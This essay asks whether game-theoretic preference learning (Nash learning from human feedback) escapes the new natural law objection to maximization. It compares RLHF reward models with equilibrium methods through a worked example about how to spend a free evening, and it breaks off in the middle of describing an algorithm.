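# Whether game-theoretic preference learning escapes the natural-law objection to maximization

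## Basic goods, pairwise preferences and the question between them

Game-theoretic preference learning is a family of methods for training language models on human judgments. People read two responses to the same request and say which they prefer. The aim is to train the model to respond in a way that people would prefer at least half the time over any alternative. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the more common method, first turns the judgments into a numerical score and then trains the model to maximize that score.

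New natural law theory is a school of moral philosophy that Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle have developed since the early 1960s, drawing on Thomas Aquinas. Its members hold that there are several basic human goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, that nobody can weigh these goods against one another, and that an instruction to bring about the most good therefore cannot guide choice. This objection seems to apply easily to RLHF, which maximizes a single number. It is less clear whether it also applies to the game-theoretic methods, which don't use that number.

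### The basic goods

Natural law theories of ethics begin with what is good for human beings and work from there to what is right. Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, gives a list of goods that he takes to represent the mainstream of the tradition:

- life and health
- knowledge
- work and play
- the appreciation of beauty
- friendship, which extends from close relationships to living in harmony with others
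- religion, meaning concern for and harmony with some transcendent source of order and value

These goods are objective on Shea's account. Knowledge, for example, is good for a person because it fulfils a human capacity, whether or not that person wants or enjoys it.

A basic good is a reason for acting that needs no further reason. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, propose finding the basic goods by asking people why they do what they do, then asking for the reason behind each answer. Someone may enter a contest in order to win. Winning needs a further reason, such as a use for the prize, so it is only an instrumental good. The questions cannot go on forever, because people do stop deliberating and act.

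Theorists who follow this procedure do not all arrive at the same list. Grisez and his co-authors count seven categories, combining knowledge and aesthetic experience into one and dividing harmony into four: with other people, among one's own feelings, between one's judgments and one's conduct, and with some more-than-human source of meaning. Finnis's 1980 book had listed knowledge and aesthetic appreciation separately, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002). Most of the lists leave out pleasure and the avoidance of pain, though these would probably be near the top of a common-sense list. The exact membership matters less for the objection to maximization, because the objection needs only more than one irreducible good, and every list includes more than one.

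The example used from here on is a user with one free evening a week who asks a language model whether to study a language, visit an isolated neighbour or join a choir. Studying the language offers knowledge, the visit offers friendship and the choir offers aesthetic experience. In practice these goods overlap, since choirs are sociable and people learn languages to talk to someone, but the example assumes that each option offers mainly one good. The seven-category list puts the language and the choir under the same heading, but the example follows Shea and the earlier Finnis in separating them. Grisez and colleagues name neighbourliness alongside friendship, so the visit fits whichever list is used.

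### Incommensurable and incomparable

Natural law theorists call the basic goods incommensurable, a term that has caused much confusion. Shea clears up some of the confusion with a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two values are incommensurable when no single scale of units can measure both. They are incomparable when no comparison of their value holds: neither is better or worse than the other, and they are not equal.

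A person can compare two options without measuring how much better one is than the other. Suppose the user thinks that visiting the neighbour would be a better use of the evening than singing, but has no idea how much better and doubts that the question has an answer. Chang describes two ways this can happen. The items may be ranked with no unit for the distances between them, or one may exceed the other by an amount that only an imprecise unit can capture. She adds that every comparison needs a "covering value", the respect in which one thing is better than another. Shea says that for basic goods, the covering value is their contribution to human flourishing.

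The measurement claim is that basic goods share no unit in which anyone could sum them. The comparison claim, which is separate, is that when two options offer different basic goods, neither option is better than, worse than or equal to the other in the good it offers. According to Shea, all natural law theorists accept the measurement claim but disagree about the comparison claim. Defenders of classical natural law theory, the older Thomistic view, typically rank the goods, most often with the goods of reason at the top. New natural law theorists deny that there is any such ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnis holds that no instance of a basic good is more valuable than, less valuable than or equal in value to a distinct instance.

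The literature does not always distinguish the two claims. The glossary published with Tollefsen's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* defines "incommensurable" as "impossible to measure or compare", which covers both. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis acknowledge a different confusion in their earlier work, between a thesis about categories of goods and a thesis about particular options. The thesis about categories is that no basic good, considered simply as such, is better than another. If two basic goods shared a measure, they would be the same kind of thing or reduce to something prior, and so would not be separate first principles. The thesis about options applies even within a single good. A beach holiday and a mountain holiday each have some appeal that the other lacks, though the reasons for taking a holiday are the same.

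Koons reads Finnis as holding that instances of the same good are also incomparable. The 1987 wording supports only the weaker claim that neither holiday offers everything the other does. A person can accept that the mountains have no sea and still judge them the better holiday. The claim that particular options are incomparable, such as those a user has for a free evening, needs more support than the holiday example provides.

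### How a model learns from comparisons

RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward. The designer ordinarily has to write a formula for the reward, but RLHF learns the objective from people's feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to two independent 2011 papers on learning from preferences. The feedback usually consists of comparisons because people cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful numerical score, but they can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

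*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three parts, the first of which is collecting preferences. Annotators compare pieces of advice rather than the evenings themselves. They see the user's question about her free evening with two candidate responses, perhaps one that recommends the neighbour and one that recommends the language, and mark the response they prefer.

Next, engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response one number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference of their scores:

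P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap moves the higher-scoring option's probability towards one. Fitting means adjusting the scores until these predicted probabilities match the annotators' recorded choices as closely as possible. Suppose the advice to visit the neighbour gets a score of 1.5, the advice to study the language 1.0 and the advice to join the choir 0.5. The formula predicts that the neighbour beats the language in 62% of comparisons, that the language beats the choir in 62%, and that the neighbour beats the choir in 73%. Under the assumption, the first two gaps determine the third figure.

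Dong (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, points out that pooling the judgments of annotators with different tastes can produce a cycle in which majorities prefer the neighbour to the language, the language to the choir, and the choir to the neighbour. Giving each option a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, because the neighbour's score would have to be higher than itself.

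Adding ten to all the scores changes none of the predictions, so a score of 2 does not mean "twice as good" as a score of 1. The gap between two scores reflects how regularly annotators choose one response over the other. But the formula also implies a model of the annotator. It is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, a more general rule on which the probability of choosing something rises exponentially with its expected utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe that rule as a model of people who maximize utility with some random error, and object that representing preferences by a utility function neglects the possibility that people's values are incommensurable.

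The last part of the method trains the policy, which is the probability distribution over responses that the model gives to a prompt. Training raises the average score and charges a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood at the start:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the size of the penalty, which makes a large difference to the advice the user hears. With the three scores above, a reference policy that gives each piece of advice a one-in-three chance, and τ at 1, the best policy recommends the neighbour about 51% of the time, the language 31%, and the choir the rest. With τ at 0.1, it recommends the neighbour more than 99% of the time, although nearly four in ten comparisons between the neighbour and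 the language favoured the language.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) calls scalar reward models the standard interface in RLHF but concedes that they compress varied preferences into a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this compression is the best that modelling preferences can achieve.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a game-theoretic alternative that replaces the reward model with a preference model, a learned function that takes two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. It then trains the policy towards the equilibrium of a game played with those probabilities. Leaving the penalty aside, this equilibrium is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average.

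### The question and its possible answers

One could argue that this change meets the natural law objection. The preference model needs no common unit for knowledge, friendship and beauty, and an equilibrium can include several responses where a score maximizer would tend to choose one.

The opposite answer is that game-theoretic preference learning only replaces one single criterion with another. Training still increases one quantity, the probability that people prefer the model's response, and treats every possible reason to spend an evening with the neighbour as a contribution to that probability.

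A third answer is that the objection itself may be unsound or misapplied. Shea argues that basic goods are comparable in at least some cases, and if he is right, part of the argument against maximizing fails. Even if the objection is sound, it may not apply to a training objective, because it concerns how a person should choose, while a training objective is an engineering tool that shapes the advice a person receives.

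A limited search found no work that applies the new natural law argument to Nash learning or any related method. The closest is *Alignment to What?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong written from within Thomistic natural law. The essay objects to RLHF and several other proposals because they take their standard from what people want, and it maintains that human well-being does not call for weighing in the first place. It objects more to using preference as a foundation than to the arithmetic of scores. If the objection succeeds, it should also count against Nash learning, which learns from what people prefer too, though this is an inference that the essay does not make.

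Writers outside the natural law tradition have raised similar objections. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticizes the focus on maximizing the fulfilment of preferences in AI ethics. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's account of conflicting values to argue that a reward model arbitrarily forces incommensurable values onto a common scale. Because this objection concerns the model's scores, a method without scores can at least begin to answer it.

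*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) places the problem earlier, in the data. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may find the two incommensurable and pick arbitrarily, or may have talked himself into a preference while deliberating. The record of his choice is the same in all three cases. Nash learning starts from the same kind of record as RLHF, so it seems to inherit this problem however it handles scores, though this is again an inference.

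The debate therefore has to be assembled from two literatures, moral philosophy and machine learning, whose authors mostly do not discuss each other. Existing arguments are attributed below by author or title, and the steps that connect the two literatures are marked as inferences.

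## The new natural law argument against maximization

New natural law theorists aimed their objection at consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which an act is right because it brings about more good than the alternatives would. In *Choice and Consequentialism*, Grisez (1977) calls a view consequentialist if it settles moral questions by appeal to a "greater good", a "lesser evil" or a "proportionate reason". He discusses the simplest version, which judges single acts by their results, and leaves readers to extend the argument to theories that judge rules by their results or that mix in other considerations. Grisez (1978) gives a fuller treatment in *Against Consequentialism*. Where the two papers conflict, the 1978 wording reflects his more considered view, according to Catholic Bridge's guide to his papers, *Moral Absolutes vs. Utilitarianism/Consequentialism/Proportionalism*.

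Grisez's main opponents were Catholic moral theologians who dissented from Church teaching. In 1987 he, Finnis and Boyle also attacked consequentialist defences of the nuclear deterrent in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*.

### The dilemma

Grisez begins by describing deliberation, because he expects consequentialists to accept the description. Deliberation starts with a conflict, as when the user with one free evening feels drawn to the language, the neighbour and the choir. She cannot do all three, and none of them promises everything she wants. If she had a settled rule for such evenings, she would follow it without deliberating. Without one, she considers what each option offers. She would immediately drop any option that had no appeal, and whichever she finally chooses, she can explain the choice by naming the good that attracted her.

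From this description Grisez argues roughly as follows:

1. The only reason a person has for choosing an option is the good it promises.
2. If goods can be measured against one another, one option may promise measurably more good than its rivals.
3. A person then has every reason to choose that option that she has to choose a rival, and a further reason besides.
4. If she sees this, she has no reason left to choose a rival, so she cannot deliberately do so.
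5. A moral instruction guides only someone who could deliberately act otherwise.
6. So where one option holds the greatest good, the instruction to choose it is idle. Where a real choice remains, no option holds the greatest good, and nobody can follow the instruction.

If the neighbour's company really included everything the user hoped to get from the language and the choir, she would stop wondering what to do and would not need advice. Grisez takes her continued wondering as a sign that the three options are good in different ways. He accepts "the more good, the better" as a principle that nobody questions, but says it does not apply here, because "greater good" has no definite meaning until she has chosen. Even if two options tied exactly, the instruction to maximize would permit either one and so would not help her choose.

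A consequentialist might reply that people choose the lesser good by mistake. Grisez answers that consequentialists judge a person by the facts as she sees them, so an honest miscalculation is not wrongdoing. Unconscious influences do not explain the wrong choice either, because consequentialists offer their theory as a way to compare values consciously and intelligently. He concludes that nobody could deliberately do wrong if goods were commensurable, and that a moral theory has to allow for deliberate wrongdoing.

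Grisez believes in free choice, but says that the argument needs only the familiar experience of deliberating and choosing. He points out that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all rejected free choice in his sense. The psychological theory behind such determinism, that people always follow the stronger motive, pictures choice as consequentialism does, as a pair of scales tipped by the heavier side. Grisez thinks it inconsistent to hold, as someone like Mill does, both that people necessarily choose what seems the greater good and that they ought to choose it. Tollefsen, in *The New Natural Law Theory*, reports that incommensurability has since become central to the school's defense of the possibility of free choice, especially in Boyle's work, and cites Boyle's 2002 article on free choice and incomparably valuable options.

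Most people also think that they have sometimes knowingly taken the worse course. Grisez agrees, and explains that a morally worse act can be better in some other respect, such as self-fulfilment, which he regards as incommensurable with moral goodness. He says that consequentialists cannot give this explanation, because for them the moral verdict follows from the balance of the other goods. In *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*, a reply to the critics Robert McKim and Peter Simpson, Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990) add that the argument concerns rational motives, so a person who follows her feelings against her reason is not a counterexample.

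The argument depends most on step 3. The step is obviously sound for money. Someone who turns down five pounds to take seven loses nothing, because the seven pounds include the five. But if the user decides that the visit is worth more on balance than the language class, she still goes without the language. Boyle and colleagues restrict their claim to an "unqualifiedly" greater good, one that includes whatever it exceeds. This makes step 3 true but leaves open whether consequentialists need a greater good of that kind. Shea is among those who think goods can be compared without it.

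Grisez accepts some uses of "better" and "greater good". If one language course teaches everything another does and more, at the same price and hour, the user should take the fuller course. He says that she has no choice here, except in a sense in which a computer can also choose. He also accepts technical judgments, in which someone has a definite objective, knows what each means of reaching it costs, and uses "best" to mean most efficient. But efficiency does not show that the objective is worth having, and Grisez gives the example of genocide pursued efficiently.

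### How far the incomparability extends

A person can care more about some basic goods than others even if the goods have no ranking. Wallin (2012), in *John Finnis's Natural Law Theory and a Critique of the Incommensurable Nature*, summarizes the position of Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Each of Finnis's seven goods is equally self-evidently good, none reduces to an aspect of another or a means to it, and each can reasonably seem the most important when a person focuses on it. A scholar absorbed in her work can reasonably see knowledge as the most important good, and a nurse absorbed in hers can reasonably see life that way.

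In *Fundamentals of Ethics* (1983), Finnis compares trying to measure goods against one another to trying to measure the size of a page, the weight of a book and the number six against one another. Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, cites the example to make the point that each of these has a quantity but they have no common measure. The example illustrates the measurement claim well but gives less support to the comparison claim, because people decide between friendship and knowledge all the time but never need to decide between a page size and a number.

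The dilemma requires that the options a person actually faces be incomparable, since even an abstract ranking of friendship and knowledge would not settle whether a dull visit is better than an excellent class. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, Koons, a critic of the school, quotes Robert George's statement of the thesis, which covers basic values and "their particular instantiations as they figure in options for choice". In *Christian Moral Principles*, the first volume of *The Way of the Lord Jesus*, Grisez gives the example of two parents who, on the eve of Thanksgiving, cannot decide between a leisurely family breakfast and a special church service by comparing the goods and bads of each.

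Finnis also extends the thesis to options that offer the same good, using the example of beach and mountain holidays. In their 1987 article, Grisez and colleagues discuss the holidays alongside the choice between committing adultery and remaining faithful. They think adultery is always wrong, so when they call these two options incommensurable, they mean that the reason against adultery is something other than a smaller quantity of good, not that either option is acceptable. The thesis by itself therefore does little to determine which options are acceptable.

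Melissa Moschella's *Ethics, Politics, and Natural Law* (2025) is the most recent book-length statement of the theory. In an interview about it in the Journal of Christian Legal Thought's *Natural Law in Education & Practice* (2026), she describes basic goods as "incommensurable in basic value" because each offers a distinct and irreducible kind of benefit. She says that if she writes about natural law when she could have taken dance lessons, she loses the benefit of the lessons, and that the same would be true of a choice between two kinds of knowledge, such as natural law and art history. Tollefsen is slightly more cautious, saying that *most* instances of the goods are incommensurable and that this is *generally* true of particular ways of working, playing or learning.

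Grisez and colleagues also observe that people cannot know exactly what benefit an action will bring until they have acted. They use this observation to explain practical knowledge, but it counts against measurement too. An engaged couple cannot predict what their friendship in marriage will be like, and they learn what they were hoping for only by living it. The user is in the same position with the neighbour, whom she hardly knows. Even if friendship and knowledge had a common unit, she could not yet say how many units of friendship the visits would provide.

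### Choosing without a ranking

If no option is best, people need some other way to decide. The 1987 article starts with a minimal requirement that an action have a point, meaning that a person must act for the sake of at least one basic good. Immoral acts usually meet this requirement, since they too are done for some benefit. Morality also requires that only the basic goods shape a person's practical thinking. Feelings can interfere with this by making someone ignore part of what reason recommends.

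Grisez and colleagues give the example of a library user who finds a new novel on the reserve shelf, throws away the six-month waiting list attached to it and takes the book home. She wants the novel for a good reason, since reading it is an aesthetic experience. But she wrongly pursues this good at the other readers' expense, which she would not do if she set her eagerness aside. We can reach this verdict without adding up the pleasure of the people on the list.

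Wallin quotes a more formal version from the 1987 book on deterrence. People should choose only those possibilities that they can will compatibly with "integral human fulfilment", the fulfilment of all persons in all the basic goods. The phrase can sound like a total to maximize, but the authors call it a guiding ideal and say that it supplies no reasons of its own. It moderates the reasons that the basic goods supply. Finnis's 1980 book gives more detailed guidance in nine requirements:

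- have a coherent plan of life
- show no arbitrary preference among the basic goods
- show no arbitrary preference among persons
- keep some detachment from particular projects
- do not abandon commitments lightly
- pursue good efficiently
- never choose directly against a basic good
- foster the common good of one's communities
- follow one's conscience

Efficiency is one of the theory's nine requirements, so there is some room for getting more out of limited means, but the prohibition on choosing against a basic good limits it. Tollefsen explains that new natural law theorists apply this absolute prohibition only to *intentional* damage. A ban on all damage would forbid everything, because every choice damages some good, at least by passing it over, and well-meant acts can have harmful effects. The theorists also hold an absolute norm against lying, whatever the liar hopes to achieve.

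These norms often exclude some options but leave several others. Prior commitments can then narrow the choice. Under Moschella's version of this idea, the Vocation Principle, people should choose their main commitments after serious thought about their talents, inclinations, opportunities and responsibilities and the needs of their communities, and then give priority to the goods that fit those commitments. In the interview she explains that she does not take dance lessons because she has no talent for dancing, whereas singing in a church choir develops her musical ability, contributes to worship and gives her something to do with her husband. In *Ethics, Politics, and Natural Law*, a review from a more traditional Thomist position, Harms calls the principle a novel way of ordering goods, though Finnis had already asked for a coherent plan of life.

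For the user deciding about her evening, the answer therefore depends partly on what she has already undertaken. If she is a translator, the language class fits her work, and if she has promised to look in on the neighbour, the promise counts. Moschella says that the principle is meant to secure the right attitude towards all the goods and all people, and that it will often leave several permissible options.

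The Vocation Principle comes close to a ranking at one point. Moschella says deeper participations in basic goods are more valuable than superficial ones, other things being equal, and infers that a person may reasonably give up a superficial pursuit of one good for a deeper pursuit of another. If depth can be compared across goods, a lifelong friendship would be better than a casual interest in Spanish, which would contradict the comparison claim. She may mean only that deep friendship is better than shallow friendship, and that nobody can pursue everything deeply. That reading fits her theory, but then the user cannot choose between the friendship and the language by depth alone.

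Feelings may also legitimately influence the decision. Koons lists four grounds on which new natural law theorists allow people to prefer one incomparable option to another. Two are subjective: greater attraction and prior commitment. The other two are objective but do not concern how much good an option contains. One option may break a moral norm, or one good may depend causally on another, as most future enjoyment of music depends on staying alive. If the user has made no relevant commitment and breaks no norm, she may join the choir because she would like to.

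Fairness limits this freedom when a choice burdens other people. Moschella uses the Golden Rule to check the emotional attachments that lead people to discount strangers. Her example is a juror in a murder trial who realizes that he accidentally killed the victim, whose boyfriend is the defendant. The juror has strong feelings about his own liberty and his pregnant wife, and almost none about the defendant. By imagining himself in the defendant's place, he can see that he must confess. The user's case is much milder, but if she had led the neighbour to expect a visit, she could ask how she would feel if she were waiting for it.

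### Four claims and the test that each sets

The objection to maximization combines four claims. Shea's distinction separates the measurement claim from the comparison claim. The reasons claim is about where reasons come from, and the norms claim is about acts that no result can justify. A training method could satisfy one claim and violate another. The tests in the table are inferences, since the new natural law theorists wrote about human choice.

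| Claim | What it holds | What a training method would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Basic goods share no unit in which anyone could sum them. | Reach its result without adding or averaging amounts of different goods. |
| Comparison | Of two options offering different basic goods, neither is better, worse or equal in the good it offers. | Leave such options unranked, and treat "unranked" differently from "equal". |
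| Reasons | Goods give reasons to act. The bare fact that someone prefers something does not. | Depend on what makes an option worth choosing, beyond the fact that people chose it. |
| Norms | No balance of goods can justify certain kinds of act. | Exclude those acts however well they score. |

Grisez's argument is compatible with a computer maximizing a reward score. A score is a definite objective, and finding the policy that raises it most is a technical problem of the kind he accepts. A developer who claimed only to have raised the score would not be making a moral judgment. The objection applies when someone makes the stronger claim that the highest-scoring response is the best advice for the user, and the four tests are worth applying to that claim.

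Mather gives three conditions for comparing things on a numerical scale. The scale must capture every difference that matters to the comparison, it must measure every item, and people must accept some rule for turning measurements into a verdict, such as "more is better". Ordinary reward maximization easily meets the last two. A new natural law theorist would say it fails the first, because the score does not record whether a response offered friendship or knowledge.

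Training also uses more than the order of the scores. Koons points out that a bare ranking cannot settle choices involving risk, since it does not show how far apart the options are. Nor can a ranking settle how good a policy is if it gives different advice on different occasions. In the earlier example, the neighbour scored 1.5, the language 1.0 and the choir 0.5. A policy that recommends the neighbour half the time and the choir half the time has an average score of 1.0, the same as a policy that always recommends the language. Leaving aside the penalty for departing from the reference policy, training treats the two policies as equally good. That result depends on the distances between the scores. If those distances are supposed to represent amounts of friendship, knowledge and beauty, the method fails the test.

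The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent incomparable options. Suppose annotators split evenly between advice to visit the neighbour and advice to study the language, so both get a score of 1.0. The language advice is then improved slightly, perhaps by naming a better teacher, and annotators prefer the new version to the old one 60% of the time. Its score rises to about 1.4, so the formula predicts that annotators will also prefer it to the visit 60% of the time. That would be right if the two original options were equal in value, since any improvement breaks a tie. But if they were incomparable, a better teacher need not make studying the language better than the visit.

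Optimization enlarges the effect. When the penalty strength τ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the visit and the improved class equal chances, the trained model recommends the class about 98% of the time. A small improvement within one good has nearly eliminated the other from the advice. Koons notes that new natural law theorists let people adopt private scales, so they would not object to the user ranking the options by her own tastes. But they deny that such a scale shows which option contains more good, and a reward model fitted to many annotators is not even the user's own scale.

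**Reasons.** According to the 1987 article, pleasure and pain can motivate an action but, in so far as they are not intelligible goods, give no reason for it. The reason must lie in some benefit, such as health or inner peace. On this view, an annotator's choice also needs a reason. One annotator may prefer the advice to visit the neighbour because it takes the neighbour's loneliness seriously, and another because it opens with a compliment to the user. If both mark the same response, the reward model receives the same data.

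Grisez describes a similar loss of information in consequentialist reasoning. The consequentialist weights each good according to his own earlier commitments, then mistakes the resulting preference for a fact about the options. His advice to choose the greater good amounts to "Choose as I would choose." Reward modelling does something comparable, but openly. Engineers make the mistake Grisez describes if they call the result the best advice, but not if they describe it as what annotators tend to prefer.

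Ordinary reward maximization therefore fails the reasons test when preference is the final standard. It could do better if it treated preferences as evidence of which response has better reasons behind it. Annotators who think carefully about what is good for the user may well choose that response, and learning from their judgment is consistent with the theory. The method would still need a way to detect choices that were not based on such judgment.

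**Norms.** Suppose the model could get the user to visit by telling her, falsely, that the neighbour had asked after her. Tollefsen's account excludes this lie even if the visit would do both women good. Engineers can discourage the lie by lowering its score, but this doesn't exclude it. A lie persuasive enough to score 2.0 before a deduction of 1.0 ties with the honest advice to study the language. A larger deduction makes the lie rarer, but at a final score of −5, with τ at 1 and a reference policy that gives all four responses equal chances, the trained model still tells it about once in 1,300 answers. At smaller values of τ the chance becomes negligible, though never exactly zero while the score is finite.

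Developers can satisfy the norms claim by removing forbidden responses before training compares the rest. This is the easiest of the four tests for reward maximization to pass, because it only requires limiting the responses the method may maximize over. The restriction would have to closely match the new natural law norm, which prohibits only intended damage. A rule against every response that leads to harm would also block the advice to join the choir whenever the neighbour would be lonely as a result. Even with the right restriction, the method would still rank the permitted responses by a single score, and Grisez says that a mixed theory of this kind fails to the extent that it remains consequentialist.

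## How equilibrium-seeking over pairwise preferences works

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed NLHF as an alternative to RLHF that starts from the same comparisons.

### The preference model

Write P(y beats y′) for the preference model's estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. The two directions must sum to 1:

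P(y beats y′) + P(y′ beats y) = 1

A response therefore scores one half against itself. A person with no preference between two responses counts as one half for each.

Munos and colleagues build the preference model from an existing language model. They show it a text and two candidate summaries, ask which summary is better, and convert its output into a number between 0 and 1. They then fine-tune it on the annotators' recorded choices. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the number for each pair would equal the share of people who prefer the first summary. Unlike a set of scores, the model could then reproduce a cycle of majority preferences.

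### The game and its equilibrium

The game has two imaginary players, each of whom chooses a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that people prefer the first player's answer. The first player's payoff is this probability, averaged over prompts and the policies' possible responses. The second player's payoff is 1 minus the first player's, which makes this a constant-sum game.

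The method aims for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = the policy π that maximizes, over all policies, the minimum over rivals π′ of P(π beats π′)

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because a rival could copy it. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee one half. According to the theorem, the highest payoff one player can guarantee in such a game equals the lowest payoff to which the other can hold her. The game is the same for both players, so that payoff must be one half.

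A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. If both players use π*, each wins half the time. Neither can do better by switching, since no policy beats π* more than half the time. This holds on average, so a particular response from π* may still lose to a particular response from another policy.

### Three kinds of annotator

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from reward maximization with three responses and three types of annotator. The sizes of the groups depend on a number ε, which is 0.1 here. With the three pieces of advice about the free evening as the responses, the annotators divide as follows:

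- 23.3% prefer the visit to the language
- 38.3% prefer the language to the choir
- 38.3% prefer the choir to the visit

Each type has no preference in the other two comparisons. The visit beats the language 61.7% of the time, counting all of the first group and half of everyone else. By the same method, the language beats the choir and the choir beats the visit, each 69.2% of the time, so the majorities form a cycle.

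A Bradley–Terry reward model has to turn this cycle into a ranking. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the scores follow the average win rates:

| | Language | Visit | Choir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against the other two | 53.8% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Fitted score (approximate) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Share of recommendations, reward maximization without penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
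| Share of recommendations, equilibrium without penalty | 38.3% | 38.3% | 23.3% |

Reward maximization always recommends the language, though most comparisons between the language and the visit favour the visit. The equilibrium policy recommends each of the three options some of the time. Suppose a rival policy always recommends the language. It ties when the equilibrium policy also recommends the language, wins 38.3% of the time against the visit, and wins 69.2% of the time against the choir. If a tie counts as half a win, the rival's average win rate, weighted by how often the equilibrium policy recommends each option, is exactly one half. A rival that always recommends the visit, or always the choir, also averages one half, so no mixture of the three can do better than that against the equilibrium policy.

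In a three-way cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the shares don't measure how much people value each option. The choir gets the smallest share because the margin between the visit and the language is the smallest. A user who hears about the choir less often cannot infer that annotators think less of singing.

The equilibrium is less sensitive than the reward maximizer to small changes in the mix of annotators. If the first group grows from 32.3% to 34.3%, with the other two shrinking equally, no equilibrium share moves by more than about two percentage points, but the reward maximizer switches entirely from the language to the visit. Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" for these reasons. This assumes that disagreement among annotators should appear as variety in the advice, though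 a user who asks once still gets only one recommendation.

The example also includes a pattern that matters for incomparability, although Munos and colleagues do not discuss it. The first group prefers the visit to the language but has no preference between either of them and the choir. If "no preference" meant equal in value, the visit and the language would both equal the choir, and therefore each other. A preference model can reproduce this group's judgments, which no set of scores can do, but it records the missing preference as one half, the same number it would give an exact tie.

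### Two further differences from scores

A reward model can change when engineers collect different comparisons, even if nobody's preferences change. Munos and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit the preferences perfectly. In the three-type example, the language scores highest if annotators compare all the pairs equally often. If they rarely see the choir, the scores depend mostly on comparisons between the language and the visit, and the visit scores highest. An ideal preference model does not have this problem, since it estimates each pair separately. A real one will be less accurate for pairs unlike most of its training data.

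The second difference arises even when the scores fit perfectly. Suppose a bad response scores 0, a middling one about 0.69 and a good one about 2.20. The good response beats the bad one 90% of the time and the middling one 82% of the time, and the middling one beats the bad one 67% of the time. If engineers could choose any policy, both methods would always give the good response. But suppose a policy must give the bad response exactly twice as often as the good one. A policy that gives the bad response two-thirds of the time and the good one a third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the middling response also satisfies the rule, since it never gives the other two. Its average score is lower, at 0.69, but people prefer it to the first policy in 50 of 99 comparisons.

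The averages conflict because a large lead in score adds little to a win rate that is already high. Reward maximization depends on the full distance between the scores, while the game depends only on how often one response beats another. The rule in the example is artificial, but Munos and colleagues point out that a penalty for leaving the reference policy can have a similar effect.

### The penalty and the fixed point

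NLHF uses the same kind of penalty as RLHF. Preference models are most reliable for responses like those in their training data, and engineers may want to stay close to a policy that they know is safe. Each player pays for departing from the reference policy μ:

P_τ(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ)

Munos and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty there may be several.

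The equilibrium has a simple form. If the rival's policy stays fixed, the best reply solves the same problem as RLHF, with each response's win rate against the rival in place of its score. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential of that win rate. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so it must be the best reply to itself:

π*(y) is proportional to μ(y) × exp(P(y beats π*) / τ)

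*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) gives an equivalent equation and describes it as the target of every NLHF algorithm. In the corresponding RLHF formula, the exponential contains the score r(x, y), which stays fixed as the policy trains. In the NLHF equation, π* appears on both sides. A response's win rate falls if the policy starts to favour other responses that beat it, so the win rate has to be recalculated as the policy changes.

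Suppose τ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the three pieces of advice equal chances. The equilibrium for the three-type example then recommends the language about 40% of the time, the visit 31% and the choir 28%. Against this policy, always recommending the language wins 51.8% of the time, always recommending the visit 49.3% and always recommending the choir 48.3%. With the penalty, the policy is therefore no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time against every rival, though the shortfall here is small.

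The formula also limits how far training can suppress a response. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so at τ = 0.1 the exponential can favour one response over another by a factor of at most e¹⁰, about 22,000. As with reward maximization, training can make a forbidden response very rare but cannot exclude it unless its reference probability is zero.

### Finding the equilibrium

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is to train the policy against itself, but this can fail when preferences form a cycle. A policy that favours the language learns to favour the visit, which beats it, then the choir, which beats the visit, and then the language again. In many algorithms, the average of past policies approaches the equilibrium while the current policy keeps circling. Storing and sampling from many past versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory and compute, so Munos and colleagues wanted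 an algorithm whose latest policy converges.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a variant of mirror descent, a standard optimization method that suits probability distributions. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy to make an opponent. The blend is geometric, with each response's probability proportional to (current probability)^(1−ητ) × (reference probability)^(ητ), where η is the step size.
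2. Calculate how often each possible response beats this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × win rate), then rescale the results to sum to 1. This is the new policy.

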